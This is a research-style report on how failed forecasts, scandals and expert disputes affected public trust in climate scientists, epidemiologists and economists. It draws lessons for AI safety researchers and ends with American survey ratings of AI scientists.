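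Climategate does not seem to have caused the partisan split in Americans' confidence in science, although the split appears in another long-running survey between about 2005 and 2010. *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* traces the start of the divergence between liberals and conservatives to the 1990s. It finds that until 2018 both groups mostly stayed within the range that Americans as a whole had occupied since the 1970s, so the large divergence came about a decade after the emails.

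Some of the decline among Republicans may reflect a change in who supports the party rather than people changing their minds. The political scientist James Druckman told Pearson that groups with lower trust in science, such as religious people, have moved towards the Republican party over several decades, while graduates have moved towards the Democrats. This shift is too slow to explain a 20-point fall over five years that included the pandemic, but it could account for a good part of the earlier divergence between the parties.

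### Failed predictions by individual scientists

The controversy over the stolen emails was about scientists' honesty, so it doesn't show how bad forecasts affect trust. Climate science has had plenty of those. In 2000 David Viner, who worked at the Climatic Research Unit, told *The Independent* that within a few years snowfall in Britain would be "a very rare and exciting event". Heavy snow covered much of the country in the winter of 2009–10. In 2012 the Cambridge physicist Peter Wadhams predicted that the Arctic Ocean would lose its summer ice within about four years. In September 2016 roughly four million square kilometres of ice were left.

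Climate sceptics have made wrong predictions too. The American meteorologist William Gray said in 2006 that the Earth would begin to cool within three to eight years, but it kept warming.

Critics still quote Viner's and Wadhams's failed forecasts as proof that climate scientists exaggerate. Neither the research on Climategate nor the later trust surveys measured whether people who hear about such forecasts trust other climate scientists less. Overall trust remained fairly high after these forecasts failed, so they can't have ruined it, but it might have been higher without them.

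The timing of two studies makes it hard to isolate the effect of the glacier error, which should have been the best test because the IPCC itself admitted it and newspapers around the world reported it. Leiserowitz and colleagues finished their survey about two weeks before the IPCC's statement, so it provides almost no evidence about the error's effect. Anderegg and Goldsmith looked at searches after both Climategate and the glacier error, which were too close together for their effects to be separated.

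### How well the comparison fits AI safety

When the emails appeared, climate scientists could show that they agreed on the main point. In a survey Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman had published that January, 75 of 77 specialists actively publishing on climate said human activity was a significant cause of changing temperatures. Researchers still use a similar figure. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* includes the statement that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening.

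AI researchers agree much less about extinction risk than climate scientists did about warming in 2009, and even winners of the same Turing Award disagree sharply. A critic of AI safety can therefore simply quote Yann LeCun, whereas someone who wanted to dismiss climate scientists in 2009 had to claim that nearly all of them were wrong or lying.

But a consensus protects a field less than scientists might hope. In May 2011, 40% of Americans still thought scientists disagreed a lot about whether global warming was happening. The consensus probably helped more with the MPs and other investigators, who could check it.

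Climate scientists also had more than a century of thermometer readings. NASA and another US agency kept their own temperature records, so anyone who disregarded everything from East Anglia would still have found that the world was warming. AI safety researchers can point to models' behaviour in tests, but outsiders can't repeat many of those tests, and no series of measurements shows how likely AI is to cause human extinction. If a scandal discredited one prominent group of AI safety researchers, their colleagues would find it harder to show that the field's main conclusion held without that group's work.

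Having the IPCC both helped and hurt climate scientists. It could admit the glacier error on behalf of the field, invite an outside review and change its rules. No organisation can do any of this for AI safety. But the mistaken claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 became an international embarrassment only because the IPCC had published it. If an AI forecaster gets a date wrong, governments have not endorsed it, and the forecaster's colleagues can more easily say they never agreed with it.

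Conservatives and liberals already disagreed about global warming in 2009, which is one reason so few liberals lost trust in climate scientists over the emails. If fewer people have firm opinions about AI safety, a scandal there might reduce trust in the field across a wider range of the public.

Climategate is also a better guide to how accusations of dishonesty affect trust than to how missed forecasts or rude letters do. The nearest equivalent in AI safety would be leaked messages in which researchers seemed to admit exaggerating the danger. Jacob Coxon made almost the opposite accusation, that people at the AI companies sounded calm in public about something that frightened them in private.

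## What did disputes over COVID-19 models do to trust in scientists?

The disputes over COVID-19 models are a closer parallel to AI forecasting than Climategate, which was mainly about honesty. In early 2020 epidemiologists published estimates of how many people COVID-19 would kill. Governments closed schools and businesses partly because of these estimates, and scientists argued bitterly about both the estimates and the closures. Anyone could compare the estimates with the official count within weeks, whereas a climate forecast can take decades to test.

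### 510,000 deaths if nobody did anything

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial College London published a paper usually called Report 9. They estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States would die if governments took no action and people carried on as normal, a situation they described as unlikely.

The estimate was a projection of what would happen if no one acted to slow the epidemic. Ferguson and his colleagues expected such an epidemic to infect about 81% of the population and kill about 0.9% of those infected. In Great Britain, with about 65 million people, that comes to roughly 474,000 deaths, close to what the full model produced. Britain went into lockdown a week later, so the much lower death toll that followed can't show that the estimate was wrong.

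Many people still judged the 500,000 figure as a forecast, and headlines often left out its condition. On 25 March Ferguson told MPs that, with the lockdown in place, UK deaths would probably not exceed 20,000. Critics announced that he had slashed his forecast from 500,000, but the two figures described different policies, and Report 9 already contained estimates of about 20,000 for strict, lasting restrictions. The 20,000 figure was a forecast for the policy Britain had adopted, and it was too low. Hospital deaths alone passed 20,000 a month later. Critics who accused Ferguson of exaggerating focused on the 500,000 figure, which nobody could test, and overlooked this underestimate.

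People can still criticise a conditional projection by checking its assumptions. Antibody surveys after England's first wave suggested fatality rates broadly similar to the 0.9% assumed in Report 9. People can also compare the projection with what happened in a place where its condition nearly held. Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures, and in April 2020 Jasmine Gardner and colleagues used a similar kind of model to estimate that its existing strategy would lead to about 96,000 deaths. By the end of July, about 5,700 people had died. Swedes had evidently changed their behaviour more than the model allowed for, as frightened people tend to do without orders. Report 9's largest figure is therefore a poor guide to how many lives the lockdown saved, even though it was not a failed forecast.

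The AI Futures Project could face the same problem with its dates, which assume that nobody slows AI development. The group could also publish a date based on the policies it expects. Critics could fairly test that date, but it could also turn out to be wrong, as Ferguson's estimate of 20,000 deaths did.

### Forecasts that did miss

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published forecasts that White House officials cited. On 26 March 2020, it predicted that about 81,000 Americans would die over the next four months. On 8 April, it cut the forecast to about 60,000 deaths by early August, with an upper bound of about 127,000. The American death toll passed 60,000 before the end of April and had reached about 155,000 by early August.

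The institute had fitted a curve to reported deaths, relying at first on data from Wuhan, where a very strict lockdown had brought deaths down quickly. The curve fell about as steeply as it rose, but American deaths stayed near their peak for weeks.

The institute was also overconfident in its early forecasts of the next day's deaths in each American state. It gave ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time, but Roman Marchant and other statisticians found that on some days the number fell outside the range in as many as 70% of states.

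IHME's April forecast assumed that social distancing would continue through May. Some states began to reopen in late April, but deaths passed 60,000 while most restrictions were still in force, so the reopenings don't explain the forecast's error. On 4 May the institute changed its method and raised its forecast of deaths by early August from about 72,000 to about 134,000.

### Five experiments on what Americans heard

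In May and June 2020, Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans to test how different ways of talking about COVID-19 models affected trust. They varied who criticised or supported the models, how a text presented the models' uncertainty, and whether projections had later changed. They then asked about support for using models to guide decisions on reopening the economy and for science in general.

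Dolan (2020), in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*, reports that people supported science less after reading that some Democratic governors had questioned the accuracy of COVID-19 models. The same sentence about Republican governors did little harm, and among Democratic participants it increased support for both science and the models. Praise for the science from Republican governors had no effect.

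Kreps and Kriner found the same pattern with real quotations. They showed some people a remark by Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, that disparaged the models, and others a statement by John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas. According to Cornell's summary, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), Cuomo's remark reduced support for using the models by 13% and lowered support for science in general. The summary doesn't make clear whether 13% means percentage points or a share of the original support.

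Kriner argues that Americans learned nothing new when a Republican criticised the models, because they already expected it, whereas a Democrat who did so seemed to be speaking against his own side. Surprise also mattered in Zhang's experiment with *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden. If surprise has the same effect in AI safety, an attack by a venture capital firm would do the field less harm than criticism from someone known to share its researchers' fears, such as Gary Marcus. But Kreps and Kriner tested criticism by politicians, and people might expect scientists to criticise one another.

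Kreps and Kriner also tested alarming messages that played down uncertainty. The Cornell summary gives a real example of this style, an article in *The Atlantic* that called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice". The alarming messages raised support for using the models by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science. Messages that included nuance and uncertainty were less persuasive.

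The advantage of playing down uncertainty may not last, because people who read that scientists had reversed their projections trusted science less. Kriner told Dolan that doing so could rally people at first but be "detrimental in the long run". Kreps thought politicians and journalists could admit that models are uncertain without undermining confidence in science. The results resemble those of the weight-guessing experiments, in which advisers gained from sounding sure until people learned that the advisers had been wrong.

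These experiments can't show whether the later loss outweighs the earlier gain, because reading a paragraph about a revised projection is very different from having closed a restaurant over the original one.

A politician's change of position can also reduce the influence of a scientific estimate. In early April 2020, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's latest projection of deaths. They reminded a randomly chosen group that President Trump had earlier played down the virus. People in that group trusted the government less and were less likely to revise their own estimates after seeing the projection, although the reminder was about the president, not the agency's scientists.

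### Two declarations

The best-known quarrel between scientists during the pandemic began on 4 October 2020, when Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard published the Great Barrington Declaration. They argued that lockdowns were doing serious harm and proposed "focused protection", which meant shielding old and vulnerable people while everyone else lived normally, caught the virus and built up immunity in the population.

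Ten days later, other scientists replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum. They called the idea of relying on immunity from natural infection "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". They doubted that any country could separate vulnerable people from everyone else, and pointed out that nobody knew how long immunity would last.

Each side collected thousands of signatures from scientists and doctors. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who had criticised lockdowns, later found many highly cited scientists among the leading signatories of both documents. Outsiders couldn't tell from credentials which side to believe, just as they can't with the three Turing Award winners who disagree about AI.

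On 8 October Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), privately described the declaration as the work of "fringe epidemiologists" and asked colleagues for a "quick and devastating published take down" of its premises. His email became public in December 2021, and critics of lockdowns took it as proof that officials had tried to suppress a legitimate scientific argument. Bhattacharya became director of the NIH in 2025.

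Little direct evidence exists of how this quarrel affected trust. In the American survey closest in time, taken about six weeks after the declaration appeared, strong confidence in medical scientists was only slightly lower than in April. Most people had probably never read either document. For those who heard about the email, it may have mattered more than the original argument because it gave them a reason to doubt an official's motives.

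### Trust rose before it fell

Trust in scientists rose in the first months of the pandemic, while modellers were making their most alarming estimates. In *An anchor in troubled times* (2022), Bromme, Mede and colleagues compared four German surveys of about 1,000 people each. Average trust in science and research rose from 3.44 out of 5 in September 2019 to 4.00 in April 2020. It then fell to 3.87 in May and 3.71 in November, losing about half of the gain.

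Trust also rose outside Germany early in the pandemic. Lab Online's *Public trust in scientists rose during the pandemic* reported on a survey of 113 countries and territories between August 2020 and February 2021, in which the share of people who trusted science "a lot" was nine percentage points higher than in 2018. People may have rallied behind scientists in a crisis, or had more reason to notice what scientists do.

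In the United States, trust rose less and fell much more. Since 2016, the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans how much confidence they have in medical scientists to act in the public's best interests.

| Survey | A great deal of confidence | At least a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 24% | 84% |
| January 2019 | 35% | 87% |
| April 2020 | 43% | 89% |
| November 2020 | 40% | 85% |
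| November–December 2021 | 29% | 78% |
| October 2025 | 29% | 79% |

Strong confidence in scientists fell mostly between November 2020 and December 2021. Nearly four years later it had not recovered but was still above its 2016 level.

Confidence in scientists in general has followed a similar path. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' confidence in scientists*, the share of U.S. adults with at least a fair amount of confidence fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in 2023, then rose to 77% in October 2025, when 28% had a great deal. The fall was almost entirely among Republicans, whose confidence dropped by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has changed little since.

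Finland had no comparable fall in trust. Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen (2024), in *Trust in scientific institutions and experts*, analysed five surveys with 5,448 responses between April 2020 and March 2022. Over that period, more Finns came to regard experts at the national health institute (THL) as the most reliable on the pandemic, and trust in official information about vaccines grew. Trust declined only in university experts on COVID-19. Supporters of the right-wing populist Finns Party were less likely than others to think THL had handled the crisis well. In Germany, supporters of the populist AfD were more likely to lose trust in science as the pandemic went on. But neither country as a whole had lost trust in science by the end of these surveys.

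More recent surveys outside the United States are less encouraging. The British research charity Wellcome (2026) drew on interviews with more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. Salisbury reports in *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling* that 72% of them trusted science at least somewhat, down from 80% in 2020 and 77% in 2018. Among Americans, 52% trusted science "a lot", compared with 26% of people worldwide. Pew's lower figures for strong confidence come from a different question, about whether scientists act in the public's interest. Some Americans may trust science more than they trust scientists' motives.

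In Britain, the share of people who trusted science "a lot" fell from 63% in 2020 to 34% in a survey published in April 2026, according to Pearson. Part of that drop may come from how pollsters collected the answers. More in Common, which took part in the later survey, notes that the 2020 figure came from 1,000 landline interviews. People often give more positive answers to an interviewer than to an online form.

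### Did the failed forecasts cause the fall?

Given the timing, failed forecasts probably did not cause most of the American decline. IHME's worst misses came in spring and summer 2020, and critics attacked Report 9 from March onwards, but strong confidence in medical scientists fell by only three points between April and November 2020, then by eleven over the following year.

In Germany, people became less inclined to distrust scientists for making mistakes. Bromme and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with possible reasons for distrusting scientists. Average agreement that scientists often make mistakes fell from 2.83 out of 5 before the pandemic to 2.63 in November 2020. Agreement that scientists depend on their funders was higher at both times, but it also fell, from 3.87 to 3.50.

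The British public also seems to have kept its trust in the modellers. *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling* (McCabe and Donnelly, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 504 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Asked how reliable it was to use epidemic models in public health policy, 45% gave a score of 8 or more out of 10 for the pandemic, compared with 30% for the period before it. Meanwhile, the share with no trust at all in government health advice rose from 10% to 25%. Many explained that they trusted scientists but not politicians. However, respondents rated both periods in 2021 and may have misremembered what they thought before the pandemic.

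The split between the parties is also evidence against failed forecasts as an explanation for the drop in trust, since Democrats lived through the same forecasts and lost almost no confidence. But a missed forecast can lower trust only among people who hear about it, and conservative commentators had more reason to keep reminding their audiences of Ferguson's number. The forecasts may therefore have hurt trust among Republicans by giving critics something to repeat.

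### Quarrels and changing advice

Expert disagreement doesn't explain the pattern well either. Finnish professors and doctors publicly accused THL of responding too weakly in spring 2020, and in autumn 2021 the institute clashed with the health ministry, which wanted tighter restrictions. Yet over the two years, the share of Finns who agreed that science can't be trusted because experts in the same field may disagree completely went down. Trust in university experts fell, possibly because some of them had led the criticism, but the surveys can't show whether that was the reason. Germans consistently agreed that controversies between scientists about the virus were helpful, averaging about 3.9 out of 5.

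These results come from countries where the disputes were less partisan than in the United States. Americans usually heard about the Great Barrington Declaration from people who had already taken a side on lockdowns.

Changes in official advice could have harmed trust more than disputes over models did. In February 2020 American officials told the public not to buy masks, and in April the CDC recommended face coverings. In May 2021 the CDC told vaccinated people they could stop wearing masks in most places, and in July it asked many of them to wear masks indoors again. The 2021 changes came during the year when strong confidence in scientists fell most, and Kreps and Kriner's results on reversals suggest that the changes could have contributed to the fall.

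Britons were more relaxed about changes in principle. When McCabe and Donnelly asked how people felt when government advice changed because of new scientific evidence, 44% said they trusted the advice more, 13% said less and 42% said it made no difference. But the question was only about changes based on new evidence, so someone who thinks officials changed their advice for political reasons could still truthfully answer that new evidence increases their trust.

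Pearson reports that Kathleen Hall Jamieson of the University of Pennsylvania blames some of the lost trust on scientists who failed to warn that new research might change their conclusions. This would help explain why a sensible revision could seem to people like scientists going back on their word, but not why Democrats reacted so differently.

### Policies and party leaders

Resentment of restrictions fits both the timing and the party split. By the end of 2021 Americans had been through long school closures and disputes over compulsory vaccination, and Republicans were more likely to object to the closures and the mandates. Jamieson thinks people often reject the policies that follow from science rather than the science itself. A restaurant owner who hated the lockdown might come to distrust the scientists who recommended it even if all their forecasts had been accurate.

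Attacks by politicians could explain the loss of trust equally well. Trump publicly criticised the CDC's guidance on schools and called its director "confused" about vaccines, and *An Experimental Study on how Messaging from CDC Affects Attitudes* describes attacks on public health institutions as having become "a staple of Republican politics". In Finland, none of the major parties opposed vaccination, and trust in official vaccine information grew. Kreps and Kriner found that Republican criticism had little effect, but they tested only one more sentence of it after months of such criticism, so they could hardly measure its cumulative effect.

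The surveys can't separate the effects of resented policies, changed advice and party leadership, because American Republicans experienced all three in the same year. A Democratic president also took office that January, which may have made Republicans warier of government scientists. *Political polarization of trust in science* describes the split as part of a much longer process in which both trust and distrust have grown. By that account, the pandemic sped up an existing division.

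Some of the fall may have been part of a general loss of trust that had little to do with scientists. Pew found that between 2020 and 2023 Americans lost confidence in all eight groups it asked about, including the military and business leaders. A general loss of trust can't explain why Democrats kept their confidence in scientists, but it could account for part of the fall among Republicans.

In a survey of 4,262 UK adults by King's College London and the charity Sense about Science, trust in scientists also depended less on how people judged scientists' expertise than on whether they felt scientists were on their side (Research Agenda, *Data*, 2026). Among people with low trust, 40% thought scientists cared more about social and political causes than about scientific progress, compared with about 10% of those with high trust.

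So far, few people have lost work or had to change their daily lives because a government followed AI safety experts' advice. A worldwide halt to AI development could change that, particularly for people who depend on AI for their income or medical care. If the danger then failed to appear, they might blame the experts for both the forecast and the losses caused by acting on it.

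## What did failed forecasts do to trust in economists?

Economists forecast growth, jobs and prices every few months, and people can compare the forecasts with their own wages and bills. Since 2008, economists have made three very public mistakes. Most did not see that year's financial crisis coming, the British Treasury predicted a recession that never arrived, and central banks wrongly expected high inflation to pass quickly.

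### The crash of 2008 and Michael Fish

In April 2008 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that global output would grow by 3.8% the following year. Major banks failed that autumn, and global output shrank in 2009.

Pollsters have rarely asked about trust in economists, so it is hard to say how much failed forecasts reduced it. Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025) measures whether Britons trust more than two dozen groups to tell the truth, including museum curators and estate agents, but it does not cover economists.

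On 5 January 2017 Andrew Haldane, then chief economist at the Bank of England, compared economists' failure to predict the 2008 financial crisis with a 1987 weather forecast. In October that year, the BBC forecaster Michael Fish told viewers that a woman had rung to say a hurricane was coming, but that they needn't worry (LSE, *A Remain voter called the BBC saying there was a hurricane*, 2017). That night a violent storm hit southern England and killed 18 people. Haldane said central banks had been just as reassuring before 2008 (BBC, *Crash was economists' 'Michael Fish' moment, says Andy Haldane*).

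Haldane was then asked about the economic hurricane that forecasters had predicted if Britain voted to leave the European Union. He joked that it had "been very windy in Spain", another line from Fish's broadcast, but called the criticism a "fair cop" and admitted that the Bank had expected a sharper slowdown. Some journalists merged the two answers. Newstalk's *Bank of England's chief economist admits big Brexit mistake* reported that the Brexit forecast was the Bank's "Michael Fish moment". But unlike Fish, who had wrongly reassured people, the forecasters of 2016 had alarmed them.

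Haldane blamed the failed forecasts of 2008 partly on a "methodological monoculture", according to the Institute for Government, which hosted his talk. Economists had relied on similar models, which worked well until something extreme happened. If he was right, the crisis gave people a good reason to trust many forecasters less, including those who had said nothing about banks.

### The Treasury's forecast and Michael Gove

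In May 2016, a month before the referendum on EU membership, HM Treasury published its analysis of the short-term effects of a vote to leave. It predicted a recession, about 500,000 more people out of work, and an economy 3.6% smaller than if Britain voted to remain. In its "severe shock" scenario, output would be 6% lower after two years and the pound would fall by 15%.

Britain voted to leave on 23 June. The economy grew by 0.6% between July and September, no recession followed, and unemployment fell over the next two years. But the pound had dropped about 17% by the time Haldane spoke.

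The Treasury was wrong about the recession. Its 3.6% figure is harder to judge because it compares Britain with an imaginary Britain that had voted to remain. Benjamin Born and three other economists later used a mix of similar countries to stand in for that imaginary Britain, and estimated that the vote had lowered output about 2% by the end of 2018. The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead up to the referendum* points out that any estimate would be highly uncertain because leaving the EU had no precedent, but the Treasury announced "a clear central conclusion".

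On 3 June 2016, before anyone could test the Treasury's forecast, Michael Gove, the justice secretary and a leading Leave campaigner, said that "the people of this country have had enough of experts". In Sky News' transcript, *EU: In or Out?* (2016), the interviewer Faisal Islam had shortly before listed the Bank of England, the IMF and others who opposed leaving, and asked why the public should trust Gove over them. Islam interrupted, and Gove then said he meant experts from organisations known by their acronyms, which he said claimed to know best but were "getting it consistently wrong".

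Gove's full sentence was therefore a complaint about bad forecasts. Earlier in the interview he had said that the same organisations failed to predict the 2008 crash and that many had wanted Britain to adopt the euro. But predicting a banking crisis is different from estimating the cost of new trade barriers, and he gave no reason to think that people who fail at one will fail at the other. He also attacked the organisations' motives, saying that many had taken EU money. Ten years later he told Jack, in *Did Michael Gove's 'enough of experts' rebuke change UK academia?*, that he had not intended the shorter version but thought it was true.

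### British polls after the referendum

Many Leave voters distrusted experts before the Treasury's forecast failed. Times Higher Education's *Academics take stock after Brexiteer victory over 'the experts'* (2016) mentions a pre-referendum poll in which more than half of Leave voters did not trust academics' advice on the EU. In February 2017, YouGov found that 25% of Britons trusted economists. Leave voters were 21 percentage points less likely than Remain voters to trust them, but they were also 15 points less likely to trust weather forecasters, who had taken no side in the referendum.

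In 2019 YouGov surveyed 1,641 people for the bank ING and the Economics Network, a group that supports university teaching. Of those who had voted, 45% of Leave voters and 28% of Remain voters said they had become more sceptical of economists since the Brexit referendum. ING (2019) concluded that Brexit had harmed trust in economists.

However, 51% of Leave voters distrusted economists in that survey, compared with 54% in an earlier one that the Economics Network and ING commissioned in April 2017. Leave voters' trust had apparently changed little. As with Climategate, some people may have reported losing trust they never had. Trust could also have fallen between the referendum and April 2017, but neither survey can show that.

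Leave voters' doubts were partly about economists' integrity. Only 31% of them thought economists based their comments on verifiable data, compared with 58% of Remain voters, and 26% thought economists' politics shaped what they said. Even so, 64% of Leave voters and 70% of the whole sample wanted the government to listen to economists (Economics Network, 2019). Economists at universities and think tanks came first in What UK Thinks' 2018 poll, *Whose judgement do you trust most about the issues concerning Brexit?*, although only 19% of respondents chose them.

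YouGov has since repeated its 2017 study in *The Remain/Leave divide in trust levels is still present*, which found that 26% of Leave voters and 48% of Remain voters trust economists. The gap is almost the same as before, but Leave voters now trust economists about as much as the whole public did in 2017. So trust has probably risen on both sides, even though economists made another serious mistake in the meantime.

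### Inflation that was supposed to pass

When inflation began to rise in 2021, the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England all expected the rise to be temporary. In May 2021, the Bank of England forecast that UK inflation would reach about 2.5% at the end of the year and then return to the Bank's 2% target. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made energy much more expensive, which the Bank could hardly have foreseen, but inflation had passed 5% before the invasion.

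A quarterly survey for the Bank of England asks people how satisfied they are with the way the Bank sets interest rates to control inflation. In February 2021, satisfied people outnumbered dissatisfied people by 25 percentage points, and by August the margin had fallen to 18 (Bank of England, 2021). Two years later, dissatisfied people outnumbered satisfied people by a record 21 points, according to FXStreet's *BoE Survey* (2023).

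The balance recovered to +6 in May 2025 but was back to +2 by August (Bank of England, 2025). *Consumers expect UK inflation rate to slow in 2026* (Alliance News, 2025) reported −1 for November. The balance was −2 in May 2026, in the last survey before the Bank changed pollsters (Bank of England, 2026). More than three years after inflation peaked, the Bank had regained less than half of the satisfaction it lost.

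The forecast can't account for all of the dissatisfaction. Satisfaction was lowest in August 2023, when inflation had fallen below 7% but the Bank had raised its interest rate to 5.25%. In that survey, 40% of people thought lower rates would be best for the economy, the most since 2008. Many were probably unhappy about their mortgages or about prices that had stayed high, and would have been just as unhappy if the Bank had predicted these increases. People were also rating the Bank's performance, and someone can be dissatisfied with that and still believe what the Bank says.

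### An experiment with a fictional central bank

McMahon and Rholes (2024) isolate the effect of the forecasts themselves in an online experiment, reported in *Building Central Bank Credibility*. They paid American adults to predict inflation in a simulated economy. Participants saw three years of a central bank's forecasts beside what had happened, and made their own prediction. They then saw the bank's next forecast and could revise their prediction.

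McMahon and Rholes measured the bank's influence by how far people moved towards its forecast:

weight on the bank = (revised prediction − first prediction) ÷ (bank's forecast − first prediction)

Someone who first predicted 2% and switched to 3% after seeing the bank predict 4% gave the bank a weight of 50%. The table shows the average weight for banks with different records.

| Bank's record | Average error in each of the three years (percentage points) | Weight on its next forecast |
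|---|---|---|
| Always accurate | 0.13, 0.13, 0.13 | 71% |
| Improving | 1.71, 0.65, 0.13 | 64% |
| Steady | 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 | 59% |
| Always poor | 1.71, 1.71, 1.71 | 47% |
| Worsening | 0.13, 0.65, 1.71 | 11% |

The improving, steady and worsening banks had the same average forecast error over three years, but participants almost ignored the worsening one. They gave it much less weight than a bank that had been poor all along, even though the worsening bank had the better record. McMahon and Rholes estimate that the most recent year accounted for about 98% of people's judgement of the worsening bank and 68% of their judgement of the improving one, so a bank can lose influence faster than it regains it.

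Participants had some reason to react this way, since a sudden run of errors may mean the economy has changed and the bank's methods no longer work. Central banks were in that position in 2022, after years of mostly low inflation.

The result seems to conflict with the evidence from retractions, after which the most eminent scientists lost hardly any citations. A long record may protect experts only when people already know and respect them. Participants in this study knew nothing about the bank except its last 12 forecasts.

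In another part of the experiment, the bank whose forecasts were getting worse added a written message to its forecast. A message supporting the forecast raised the bank's influence, and saying that it had done better than similar institutions raised it further. If the bank admitted to doing worse than the others, the benefit disappeared. It made no difference whether the bank blamed its errors on unforeseeable events or on its own policy mistakes. An AI forecaster who got a date wrong might likewise gain influence by showing that rival forecasters did worse.

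McMahon and Rholes also found that British government bond prices responded more strongly to the Bank of England's announcements when its recent forecasts had been accurate. Professional investors, who follow the Bank closely, seem to behave much like the participants.

### Telling people what economists think

Low trust in economists should make people less willing to adopt economists' opinions. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared a panel of 41 leading economists with surveys of about 1,000 American households on 19 policy questions. The share who agreed with a statement differed between the two groups by an average of 35 percentage points. The gap tended to be widest where economists agreed most.

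For three of the questions, Sapienza and Zingales told one group of respondents that nearly all economic experts agreed on the answer, and compared them with a similar group that was not told this.

| Statement | Public agreement, not told | Public agreement, told what experts think |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel standards for cars | 23% | 26% |
| The North American free trade agreement made Americans better off on average | 46% | 51% |
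| Stock prices are hard to predict | 55% | 42% |

The first two changes are small enough to be chance. The third went the wrong way, and nobody knows why.

Sapienza and Zingales's study can't show whether Americans lost trust in economists after 2008, because it has no figures from before the crisis. It also suggests that people who think economists are competent and honest may still reject their advice because it depends on politicians. Sapienza and Zingales asked people who preferred fuel standards whether they would accept a petrol tax if the government promised to cut their other taxes in return. Only 17% changed their minds. Of the rest, 51% said they did not trust the government to keep the promise, and just 14% said they did not trust experts.

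### Economists who don't make forecasts

Most academic economists never publish a forecast. They study subjects such as schools, wages or taxes, usually with data about the past. They could still take some of the blame for failed forecasts, because the public hardly knows they exist. In the 2017 survey for ING and the Economics Network, nearly two thirds of people chose forecasting when asked what economists do, and only 26% chose advising the government on policy. About 16% could name an economist in the public eye, but fewer than 1% of all respondents named a researcher. People were much more likely to name officials at the Treasury, the Bank of England or the IMF, or Martin Lewis, who gives advice on television about household bills.

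ING's chief economist, Mark Cliffe, thought much of the scepticism about economics came from this association with forecasting. That is plausible, but the survey questions were about "economists" as one group, so the results can't show whether people who knew the difference would trust a labour economist more than a forecaster.

The inflation of 2021 to 2023 is a rough test of whether failed forecasts reduce trust in economists, because the Bank of England was an obvious target for most of the blame. Satisfaction with the Bank fell sharply, yet trust in economists seems to have been higher in 2026 than in 2017. Either people blamed the Bank without blaming economists in general, or any loss of trust in economists was small enough for other changes to hide it. We can't tell which from two polls taken nine years apart.

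Some of the distrust has little to do with forecasts. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not To Be Trusted* argues that economists have hurt their standing more by supporting free trade, which many Americans believe has harmed them, than by making mistakes. Anand Menon, a professor of European politics, told Jack that Britons have lost trust in all kinds of authority because the economy has barely grown for nearly 20 years. Neither explanation is backed by a measurement.

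### Economists and AI safety experts

Economists resemble AI safety experts. They disagree about basic theory, including what causes inflation, and their advice creates winners and losers, so politicians have reasons to attack or embrace particular economists. The public knows only a few of them. If most people think of economists as forecasters, they may think of AI safety experts as people who predict the end of the world, and judge researchers who test models by those predictions.

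Economists have a far longer record of forecasts than AI forecasters, who have only a handful of dated predictions that anyone can check. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, now maintained by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, began in 1968, and about 40 forecasters contribute each quarter, according to *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024). *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) describes the standard statistical tests that central banks have for comparing forecasting methods and detecting when one has stopped working. It also cites a 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting, in which Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, urged the Bank to study its errors systematically.

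Published forecast scores are most useful to people who read them, such as bond traders. Most voters don't, and after half a century of published scores, three quarters of Britons still did not trust economists in 2017. McMahon and Rholes's participants also gave the most accurate bank less weight than its record deserved, even when they could see the figures. AI forecasters who publish their scores can therefore expect to gain more trust from specialists than from the public.

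Economists also lose less influence when people distrust them. The Bank of England sets interest rates even when people are dissatisfied with it, and governments need economists to prepare their budgets. AI safety experts hold few positions of that kind. If legislators stop listening to them after a false alarm, the experts have little power to act on their next warning themselves.

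## What do surveys show about trust in AI experts?

Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI technology and the people who run AI companies, but fewer about AI scientists. They usually count safety researchers as part of a larger group. The results show what people thought of AI scientists before the disputes of September 2026 and how they have reacted to warnings since.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

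The most detailed ratings come from Walter and colleagues, who asked panels of 1,500 to 1,750 American adults the 13 Annenberg questions. The table shows six of the questions. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a higher score is always more favourable.

| What respondents judged | AI scientists, February 2025 | Scientists in general, February 2025 | Climate scientists, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
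| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Not feeling superior to others | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| Not creating unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Taking responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |

Americans rated AI scientists worst on unintended consequences, and Walter and colleagues attribute the poor ratings overall to worry about those consequences. But AI scientists trail scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52), and by only 0.26 on competence. Americans seem to doubt AI scientists' motives and principles more than their ability.

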